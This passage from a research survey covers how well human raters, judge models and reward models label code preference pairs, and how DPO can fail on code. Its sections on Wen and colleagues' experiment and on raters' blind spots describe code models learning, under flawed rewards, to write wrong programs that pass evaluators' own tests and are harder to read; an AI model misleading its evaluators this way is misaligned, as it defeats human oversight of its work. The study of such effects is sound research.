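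Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who did well. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, against 97 seconds for those who accepted one. The gap was widest for a function that returned the elements two lists share, where 92% accepted the correct assertion but only 10% rejected an incorrect one that failed when the first list contained repeated values.

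Participants in this experiment judged one assertion at a time, whereas a rater giving a preference label compares two programs. Comparison probably helps, because the rater can focus on the places where the programs differ. That may be one reason the CodePrefBench developers chose the wrong program in only 5.7% of correctness pairs. Comparison helps less when both programs contain bugs, or when they are written so differently that they have little code in common.

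Reviewers also miss bugs when they have more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in answers written by ChatGPT and had other contractors review the result. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught substantially fewer of the hidden bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to how short the human reviews were, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of some of the bugs. The finding matters for preference data because these reviewers came from the pool of contractors who labelled ChatGPT's training data.

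*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. The participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same, so these reviewers did not accept AI-labelled code without checking it. We don't know whether the extra attention helped, because the researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them.

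Neither of the 2026 studies overturns the older results, and Kaufman and Murali's strengthens the earlier finding that programmers can be confident when they are wrong. Reviewers also reject acceptable code. In METR's study, described earlier, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

### Why the average error rate can mislead

A reward model can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. If raters pick the correct program in 85% of pairs and err at random in the rest, the correct program still scores 1.73 points higher under the Bradley-Terry model, and reinforcement learning still pushes the policy towards correct code. Random mistakes shrink this gap, but developers can compensate with more data.

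Suppose instead that the raters are right 90% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, which all contain a hard-to-see bug. Their overall accuracy is again 85%. But on the hard pairs they prefer the buggy program 60% of the time, so a reward model that learns to recognise such pairs scores the buggy program about 0.41 points higher than the correct one. More labels from the same raters would only make the model's estimate of that gap more precise.

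A policy worsens the effect of raters' errors because it determines which programs they see. The invented figures below describe a code model that can answer a request in three ways, before and after training on the raters' approval.

| Program | Raters approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Crashes on every input | 5% | 50% | 10% |
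| Fails only on an empty list | 80% | 10% | 50% |

Approval rises from 46.5% to 76.5%, although the share of programs that are correct does not change. Raters are as careful as before, but they now approve 67.5% of wrong programs, up from 17.5%, because the model has learned to write programs with a fault they miss instead of the faults they catch. It learned this because plausible programs are easier for it to learn to write than correct ones. If correct programs were just as easy to learn, the same reward would lead the model to write them, since raters approve them slightly more often than plausible wrong ones.

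An accuracy figure such as the 84.9% in CodePrefBench describes how well raters judge only the programs that the researchers chose. A policy trained against the raters' judgement writes different programs, and the raters' accuracy on those may be much lower.

### Training a code model on what people check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect experimentally in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the pipeline of labels, reward model and policy described at the start. The experiment's programming tasks came from APPS, a collection of hard algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

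Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The substitute therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the untrained model's programs passed most often. This is not a preference model, because nobody compared two programs. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

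Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter code model on the reference solutions and then trained it with reinforcement learning on this reward. Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model wrote before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. They had 10 minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a confident and correct verdict.

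Evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, although the programs' true correctness barely changed. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. Nine of the ten evaluators were less accurate on the later programs, even though the group spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

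The wrong programs had changed in several ways:

- They passed the evaluators' own tests. The earlier wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while the later ones could pass all three to five.
- They were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on tests.
- They contained fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

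In one problem, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear layout let evaluators find the faulty function quickly. The later program passed only 26.8% of the tests, but it passed every test the evaluators tried. Training with a reward that ignored style produced messy programs that didn't work, and the mess made their faults harder to find. This differs from the risk discussed in the previous section, that a neat program may not work.

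The model never saw the evaluators or their tests during training. It could still mislead them because they and the reward both relied on a few easy cases and so missed the same kinds of errors. A reward that imitates human judgement imperfectly is therefore enough to train a model to mislead evaluators.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model on an oracle reward, given only when a program passed every test for its problem. They repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators approved increased much less than it had under the two-test reward. On the programming task, the evaluators' confidence also predicted more reliably whether they were right. The comparison supports the view that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong programs persuasive.

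### How well the experiment holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the experiments and found serious flaws. Their criticism is strongest for a separate task, answering questions about a long story. The software had cut the stories so short that, for more than 85% of the questions, the model couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model never received the stories at all. When they repaired one version of this task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour towards the reward model disappeared.

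The flaws in the programming task are milder. The critics report on ICLR Blogposts that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). A tight limit could push a model towards dense code that people find hard to read. The critics didn't repeat the programming training or the study with human evaluators. In another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply in that version that popular training software commonly cuts text short and that companies with less computing power face the same limits.

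The oracle-trained model fooled evaluators much less often, so if its training used the same length limits, the dense code forced by those limits can't be the whole explanation. Even so, the programming result rests on ten students, one small model and a reward made of two tests, and the comparison of evaluators before and after training only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The experiment shows that optimisation can find the gaps in how people check code, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens when developers train a large model on real preference pairs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment demonstrates it.

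### Model-written critiques as a remedy

If raters miss bugs, a language model could point them out before the raters choose. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to do this. It reads a request and an answer, quotes suspicious passages and comments on each. The training used bugs that the contractors had hidden, because a rater who already knows about a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

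On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When a contractor reviewed one of these criticized answers with the critique, they substantially lowered its rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they did so in only 6% of cases. The gap overstates the benefit of reading a critique, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and most of these answers weren't code. But it does show that one rater's "flawless" label is weak evidence that an answer has no flaws.

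CriticGPT also invents bugs. In one example, it criticised a human-written encryption program for at least one bug that wasn't there. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of these false alarms, and the edited reviews covered more real problems than reviews contractors wrote without help. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. That figure matches the share of comparisons in which other contractors preferred the assisted review, so it measures the quality of written reviews, not the accuracy of preference labels.

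McAleese and colleagues tested label accuracy directly, using pairs of solutions to hard competition problems in which one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing one and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and showing them a model's critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find each pair but generated only one critique per solution. The critic was an early model of GPT-4's size, so a current one may well do better.

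Kaufman and Murali's experiment gives another reason for caution. Participants saw a model-written explanation with most of the assertions, but the explanations did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, 54.3% of judgements were right, a lower rate than with complete explanations or with no explanation (62.7%). Yet participants felt more confident with the incomplete explanations than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A critique that names two minor bugs and misses a serious one could give a rater the same false sense of having checked everything, although the experiment tested explanations of what code does, not lists of its faults.

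Raters who share a critic could also make more of the same mistakes. Three raters working alone may overlook different bugs, so a majority vote removes some of their errors. If all three rely on the same critique, they are likely to miss any bug it omits, and a policy can learn to write programs with those bugs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that such consistent new biases could make training worse. They didn't test this by training a code model on critic-assisted labels, though OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to add such critics to its labelling process.

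## How accurately judge models and reward models choose the better program

Because human labels are expensive, developers often use models to compare programs instead. By late 2026, models could tell with few errors whether a short program was correct. Judge models and reward models are less reliable on harder programs and on qualities such as speed and readability. A model that is accurate on a benchmark may still work poorly as a reward in training.

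### Reading one program or two

A judge can read the two programs separately or together, and it can answer immediately or write out its reasons first. These choices affect how much it costs to run and the kinds of mistakes it makes.

A scalar reward model takes the request and one program as input and outputs a number. It generates no text, so it needs little compute, and ranking 40 candidate programs takes only 40 runs. Each program has a single score, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. But the model scores each program without access to the alternative, so to penalise program A in the order-value example, it would have to detect the missing check for an empty list from A alone.

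A pairwise judge reads both programs, so it can focus on the lines where they differ. In a version that needs little compute, Liu and colleagues train a model to answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and take whichever is more probable. The total compute grows quickly with the number of candidates, since 40 programs form 780 pairs, or 1,560 readings if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

Many judges favour a program partly because of its position. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that swapping the two programs changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14%. Averaging the judgements from both orders reduces this bias. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports a slight gain from doing so. It also reports that its pairwise reward model was more accurate than one that scores answers separately, except on an easy benchmark where they were about equal.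 Averaging doesn't prevent a judge from making intransitive choices, the cycles described earlier. Paul and colleagues point out that ranking a list with such a judge takes special prompting techniques.

A generative judge writes its reasons before its verdict, whether it reads one program or two. Writing an analysis lets it trace a program through an example, and developers can inspect the result, but generating text costs much more than producing one token. Liu and colleagues estimate that their one-token judge, built on a model with 12 billion parameters, costs about 1/34 as much per pair as the general-purpose model Llama-3-70B and about 1/1,200 as much as Llama-3.1-405B, which in turn costs a hundredth as much as three human developers. They also trained small models to give reasons and compared them with one-token versions in 16 matched tests. The one-token versions were more accurate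 on correctness in 9 tests, but the versions with reasons had the better average across correctness, efficiency and security in 13.

Generative judges lose precision when they grade each program separately. Jiang and colleagues asked ten models to mark programs from 1 to 5 and found that 37% to 60% of pairs ended in a tie. One of these models, Qwen3-14B, marked the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, marked the wrong one higher in 7.6%, and tied the rest. If each tie counts as half a correct choice, its accuracy is 68.9%, compared with about 72% when it saw both programs together. Most of the missing accuracy therefore comes from ties rather than wrong choices.

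One way to get finer scores is to use the model's probabilities instead of its written mark. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer YES or NO when asked whether an AI agent has fixed a software issue. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

### Models and developers on the same pairs in 2024

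Liu and colleagues gave the CodePrefBench pairs to language models as well as to the developers described in the previous section, and told each model which quality to compare. The table shows accuracy in percent, counting an undecided answer as half correct. The last column covers the pairs where developers had agreed on which program they would rather use.

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Developers' choice |
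|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 84.9 | 74.9 | 59.7 | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.9 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8 | 81.2 | 99.5 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8 | 79.9 | 98.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 66.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 66.6 | 78.5 | 58.3 |

The best model was 16 points less accurate than the developers on correctness, and the smallest models did no better than guessing. The developers' notes suggest that the gap exists partly because people can check correctness by testing a program by hand. The models had to work out the result by reading the program.

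On security the order was reversed, and five models scored above 97%. The models only had to recognise which of two similar programs was the repaired one, so these scores don't show that they could find vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored much lower because it called many pairs equal, although the prompt asked for a definite answer.

Labels from the best models of 2024 would therefore have had different errors from human labels. The models would have gotten nearly a third of the correctness labels wrong, but almost none of the security labels.

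### Harder programs and newer judges

The CodeJudgeBench pairs are harder. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 and had strong models of the time write the candidate answers. They labelled an answer good if it passed every test and bad otherwise. The resulting 5,352 pairs cover three tasks: writing a program, repairing a faulty one, and predicting the correct output for a test.

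The researchers tested 26 judges and showed each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 82.0% on written programs, 84.9% on repairs and 79.5% on tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.3% on written programs here, compared with 65.8% on correctness in CodePrefBench.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better than models that didn't. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 65.6% over the three tasks, while Self-Taught-70B, a model nearly nine times as large that Meta trained specifically to judge, averaged 56.4%. Special training as a judge didn't reliably help reasoning models either. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little code and too many general human preferences.

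Accuracy also depended on which model had written the programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90.5% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 72.9% of pairs it had written itself. It may miss the same errors when judging programs as when writing them, or a stronger coder's mistakes may be harder to see. If the second explanation is right, a fixed judge would become less accurate as training improved the policy.

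Newer models make far fewer errors on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six current models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model read one Python or Java program at a time and judged whether it met the written requirement. The models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones.

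Farrag didn't test pairs, but we can estimate from these rates how the models would do on them. If a model's errors on the two programs were independent, it would accept only the correct program in about 95% of pairs and give both the same verdict in nearly all the rest. With half a point for each tie, its accuracy would be almost 98%. Many of the programs come from the same two collections of simple tasks as the CodePrefBench correctness pairs, on which developers beat the best model of 2024. The comparison is rough because many of Farrag's buggy programs contain planted faults, while CodePrefBench used models' own mistakes. Even so, developers probably no longer beat the best models on short programs.

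Farrag's figure of 3.7% depends on corrected labels. Under the labels that survived a first audit, the models appeared to reject 10.6% of correct programs. Further checks found real defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit, and many of the apparent judging errors came from models rejecting these programs. In the release Farrag examined, the test code for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a popular set of tasks, defined its checks but never ran them. When a benchmark has such errors, a judge that finds a real bug can be marked wrong, so the benchmark understates the accuracy of the best judges most.

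Prompting the models to also provide an explanation and a fix made them stricter. They rejected 5.9% of correct programs, up from 3.7%, and accepted 0.8% of buggy ones, down from 1.0%. However, 93.1% of their fixes for buggy programs passed the task's tests.

Results from short programs may not carry over to other code. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 study in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A judge that rejects most correct designs would produce many ties and few useful labels.

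Small judges still accept many wrong programs, and using several of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had three models judge wrong answers to contest problems, and the models accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of these answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong program about 7% of the time. They did so 16% of the time, although they came from two model families. Requiring a unanimous vote removes many errors but still lets through bugs that all the judges miss.

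### Five qualities in eight languages

CodePrefBench and CodeJudgeBench provide little evidence about code outside small exercises and contests. Paul and colleagues built Themis-CodeRewardBench, released in May 2026, to cover more kinds of code. It contains about 8,900 pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Its five criteria are functional correctness, execution efficiency, memory efficiency, security, and readability and maintainability.

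Some of the pairs come from earlier datasets, including contest programs with known bugs, slow and fast solutions to the same problem, and code before and after a security fix. The rest come from changes developers made to public GitHub projects, with the version after each change counted as the better one.

That assumption fails for many changes, so Paul and colleagues filtered them in several steps:

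- They kept changes to a single file and used trained classifiers to find those that addressed one of the five criteria.
- They required that the project had accepted the change and never reversed it, and that the project had at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.
- They had several language models check each change and removed any with mixed or unclear purposes.
- A model then wrote a request that either version of the code could answer.

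Paul and colleagues tested more than 40 existing reward models on these pairs. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of them. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B was the best existing model on correctness, and Athene-RM-70B was the best on execution efficiency.

| Reward model | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
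| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |

AceCodeRM-32B was built for code, yet it does no better than guessing on readability and security. Its developers trained it on pairs of good and bad programs, so it may have learned little about other qualities. More than half of the benchmark's pairs concern correctness, so a reward model can have a respectable overall average even if it can barely tell which program is faster. The memory results are less certain than the others because they rest on fewer than 300 pairs.

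These efficiency scores are well below the 78–81% that large general models reached on CodePrefBench in 2024, but both the pairs and the task differ. Most of these reward models can't be told which quality to judge, so they give a single score that covers both correctness and speed. The Themis project's own reward models, which receive a criterion prompt, reached 85% on execution efficiency and 94% on correctness. They have an advantage because their training pairs were gathered in similar ways to the test pairs, but their results show that the labels are consistent enough for a model to learn.

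Even the high scores on correctness depend on where the code comes from. Most existing reward models did substantially worse on bug fixes from real projects than on contest programs. In one set of 37 pairs, only a handful of existing reward models could reliably tell a fully correct program from one that passes most but not all of the tests. The set is too small to rank the models precisely, but the weakness matters because a policy that has already learned to avoid obvious errors produces many partly correct programs.

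Several generative reward models scored far below the 50% expected from random choice. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of written scores. Presumably many pairs received equal scores, which the benchmark counted as failures.

No test can settle how readable code is, so researchers compare judges with human ratings. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed 124 Java methods that nine computer science students had rated for readability. They held out one student at a time and measured how closely that student's ratings matched the median of the other eight. Mistral Large, the best commercial judge in an earlier study, matched the students' median less closely than a held-out student did. He and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on this benchmark and two others, which cover code summaries and descriptions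 of changes. The newer models brought no consistent improvement, in contrast to the large gains on correctness.

### Comments, names and length

Comments can make judge models less accurate about correctness, even though they don't affect what a program does. Liu and colleagues normally removed comments from code before testing judges on correctness. When they left the comments in, the accuracy of two judges they had trained fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. Accuracy on efficiency and security changed by less than two percentage points. Training the judges on code with comments didn't solve the problem and lowered their average accuracy further. The researchers suspect that models are biased towards text written by models, and that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing.

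Jiang and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. Across 12 judges, removing comments lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, while showing the coding model's whole answer, including its explanation, raised it to 71.4%. The difference may come from how the two benchmarks form pairs. In the CodePrefBench correctness pairs, models wrote the wrong programs but not the correct ones, so a judge biased towards model-written comments will tend to choose the wrong program. In CodeJudgeBench, models wrote both programs, so the comments don't bias the judge towards either one and may help it interpret the code.

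Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, changed the appearance of programs without changing their behaviour. They took 2,000 human-written contest programs in five languages, half of them correct, and asked six models whether each one worked. The table shows results for Python, in percent.

| Judge | Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
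|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 84.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | A comment calls the code correct | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | Comments misdescribe the task | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Random 24-letter variable names | 84.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Eight functions that the program never uses | 89.3 | 46.7 |

These changes mostly affected how readily the judge accepted a program, whether or not it worked. The average of the last two columns never falls by more than 4 points, so a benchmark that reports only overall accuracy would barely show the effect. Much of the effect should cancel out when both programs in a pair have the same feature. When only one has it, the comparison is unfair, and a policy trained on such verdicts could raise its reward by making every program longer.

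Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging, which reduced the influence of most of these features, but its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of these shifts may not apply to current models.

Descriptions placed beside the code can have similar effects. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used CodeJudgeBench pairs and added a short note about each program to the judge's prompt. Without notes, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the correct program 67.5% of the time when that program came first and 75.4% when it came second. A note calling the first program a refined revision raised accuracy to 76.7% when the first program was correct and lowered it to 65.5% when the second was correct.

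Some notes made judges less likely to choose the answer they described. When a note described the correct program's answer as long and highly detailed, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.6%, although Moon and colleagues found that extra code made a judge more favourable. Judges may therefore respond differently to being told that an answer is long than to reading a long program. A stronger GPT model's accuracy at choosing the correct test also fell, from 77.5% to 62.5%, when a note described the correct answer as having rich formatting and trivia.

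Paul and colleagues tested reward models on pairs that other researchers had altered to mislead a judge. CodeScaler-8B chose the correct program in 72–75% of these pairs, depending on the programming language. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B did so in 56–63% and Athene-RM-70B in 52–54%, which is close to guessing. All three scored 87–89% on the ordinary correctness pairs. The largest Themis reward model scored 81–83% on the altered pairs and 94% on the ordinary ones.

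### What pairwise accuracy predicts about training

Choosing the best of several programs is harder than choosing between two, because a single error can lead the judge to select a bad program. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right 80% of the time would prefer a correct program to all four wrong ones only 41% of the time. Jiang and colleagues tested how often a judge preferred a correct program to every wrong answer to the same problem. On programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason-Nemotron-14B succeeded in 29.9% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 37.2%, although the two models had almost the same pairwise accuracy on written programs. The researchers attribute the gap to AceReason-Nemotron-14B's stronger preference for one position.

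Scalar reward models can differ even more. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 solutions to each contest problem and measured how well they placed fully correct programs in the top ten. On C++ problems, CodeScaler-8B scored 94.7% and Athene-RM-70B scored 24.9%, although their pairwise accuracies on correctness were 87.4% and 87.7%. Athene-RM-70B had the highest overall pairwise accuracy of any existing model they tested, but its scores for the 40 C++ solutions had almost no correlation with the programs' test results.

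Cases like this seem to be exceptions. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general benchmark for reward models, found that accuracy on its questions strongly predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. The link was less simple for reinforcement learning, where results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

One reason, as with human raters, is that benchmarks and training use different programs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during policy training a reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so accuracy measured on other models' answers may be misleading.

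Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the score difference. Suppose a reward model gives every correct program a score of 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the policy learns slowly because a correct program gets only 0.02 more reward than a wrong one. *RewardBench 2* cites earlier evidence that training results depend on the spread of scores among a policy's answers as well as on the reward model's accuracy.

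Shum and colleagues trained two early reward models to score an agent's attempts at fixing software issues. When used to pick the best of several attempts, the models raised the share of fixed issues by 4.7% and 4.5%. But when they were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the first improved smoothly, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

The models differed on two other measurements. The first model's AUC was higher by 0.095. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. It is also a kind of pairwise accuracy, but it includes comparisons between attempts at different issues, whereas a preference pair always concerns one request. The first model's calibration error was also a third of the second's. Calibration is how well the scores match the real chance of success. A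 model is badly calibrated if, for example, only 60% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed.

A reward model can pick the best attempt at each issue and still score a failed attempt at one issue higher than a successful attempt at another. Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent this, since it compares only the scores of attempts at the same issue. Shum and colleagues compared just two models, so their experiment doesn't show how high a reward model's AUC must be or how well calibrated it must be. Reinforcement learning with their final reward model, which they developed with all three measurements in mind, raised the share of issues fixed by 3 percentage points over training on test results alone.

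## What goes wrong when a code model is trained directly on pairs

Because direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs, developers don't have to build a reward model or generate and score new programs during training. The method is still common. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred language models trained with DPO on more than 200,000 pairs, and names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that used the method.

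DPO has improved some code models and made others worse. In one experiment, the trained model couldn't solve a single problem.

### What the DPO loss rewards

For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(β × margin)

margin = [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)]

π(chosen) is the probability that the policy writes exactly the chosen program given the request. A model writes a program token by token, so the logarithm of this probability is the sum of the program's token log-probabilities. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO. Each bracket measures how far training has raised or lowered a program's log-probability, and the margin is the difference between the two changes. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. A smaller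 β lets the policy move further away.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model, the best possible policy satisfies

r(program) = β × log(π(program) / π_ref(program)) + a constant for the request

The constant is the same for both programs, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO uses the rest of the expression in place of the reward model's score.

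This loss depends only on the margin. Suppose the chosen program is an order-value function that handles an empty list, and the rejected one crashes on it. Training lowers the chosen program's log-probability by 4 and the rejected program's by 9, so the margin grows from 0 to −4 − (−9) = 5. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, and training appears to be working. But the policy is now e⁴, or about 55, times less likely to write the correct program. The loss would be the same if the chosen program's log-probability had risen by 5 and the rejected program's hadn't changed.

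### When the chosen program becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers during training, even as the loss goes down. The lost probability has to go to other answers. This is harmless if they are just as good, such as the same function with different variable names. Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers.

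*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) showed that preference training can fail catastrophically even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, using DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen answers also became less likely on held-out data.

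According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. A program that wins 80% of its comparisons can therefore become less likely if the model implies it should win 90%.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on code by training three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 pairs and tracking the average log-probability of several kinds of program. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen programs made them steadily more likely. DPO made every kind less likely, and the rejected programs fell furthest. The chosen programs lost probability even when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on them first. The probability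 moved to the output that was already most likely under the model.

An example from Yin and colleagues shows how training directly on pairs with DPO can lower accuracy. Before training, a model writes the chosen program 30% of the time, the rejected program 20% of the time and a third program 50% of the time. If DPO changes these shares to 20%, 0% and 80%, its loss is zero, the lowest possible value. If only the chosen program is correct, the model now solves the task 20% of the time instead of 30%. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, reaches zero loss only when the model always writes the chosen program.

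### Blaming a whole program for one wrong token

Most of a faulty program is usually fine, but the DPO loss adds up all of its tokens. Suppose a model writes two versions of a 60-token function that differ only at token 20, where the correct version has "<=" and the faulty one has "<". The loss treats the tokens as follows:

- Tokens 1 to 19 are the same text after the same request, so their probabilities are equal in both programs and cancel.
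- At token 20, training makes "<=" more likely and "<" less likely, as intended.
- Tokens 21 to 60 are the same text in both programs, but they follow different versions of token 20. Training pushes their probability up after "<=" and down after "<".

Of the 41 tokens that affect the loss, 40 contain no error. The margin can grow without any change in the probability of the faulty "<" at token 20. If the log-probability of each later token falls by 0.2, the rejected program's total falls by 40 × 0.2 = 8. The model is then just as likely to make the mistake, but less likely to write the rest of the function correctly after making it.

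*Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument with a 17-line program in which only line 16 is wrong. The error in line 16 is no reason to write line 17 differently. In principle, DPO can learn from many varied pairs which tokens caused the error. Ren and colleagues argue that this takes more data than is usually available for code, because few training problems come with tests.

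Their remedy uses fill-in-the-middle, the ability of many code models to write a missing passage given the text on both sides. The researchers remove one block from a correct program, such as a loop or an "if" statement, and the model writes five replacements. They put each replacement into the program and run the tests. A replacement that passes and one that fails form a pair, and the loss covers only the replaced block. Training starts with short blocks and moves on to longer ones.

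Ren and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the 5,000 training problems in APPS. Their method beat ordinary DPO by an average of 1.5 to 1.6 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the smallest model solved 6.7% before this training, 7.8% after DPO and 10.8% after their method.

To check the explanation, they put the code after the block back into the loss. The smallest model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.8% to 8.2%. Adding the code before the block as well barely changed the score (8.1%), as expected if that code's contribution cancels out. Scores on the other benchmarks changed little, and one rose by nearly two points. The direct evidence that shared endings do harm therefore comes from one small model on one benchmark.

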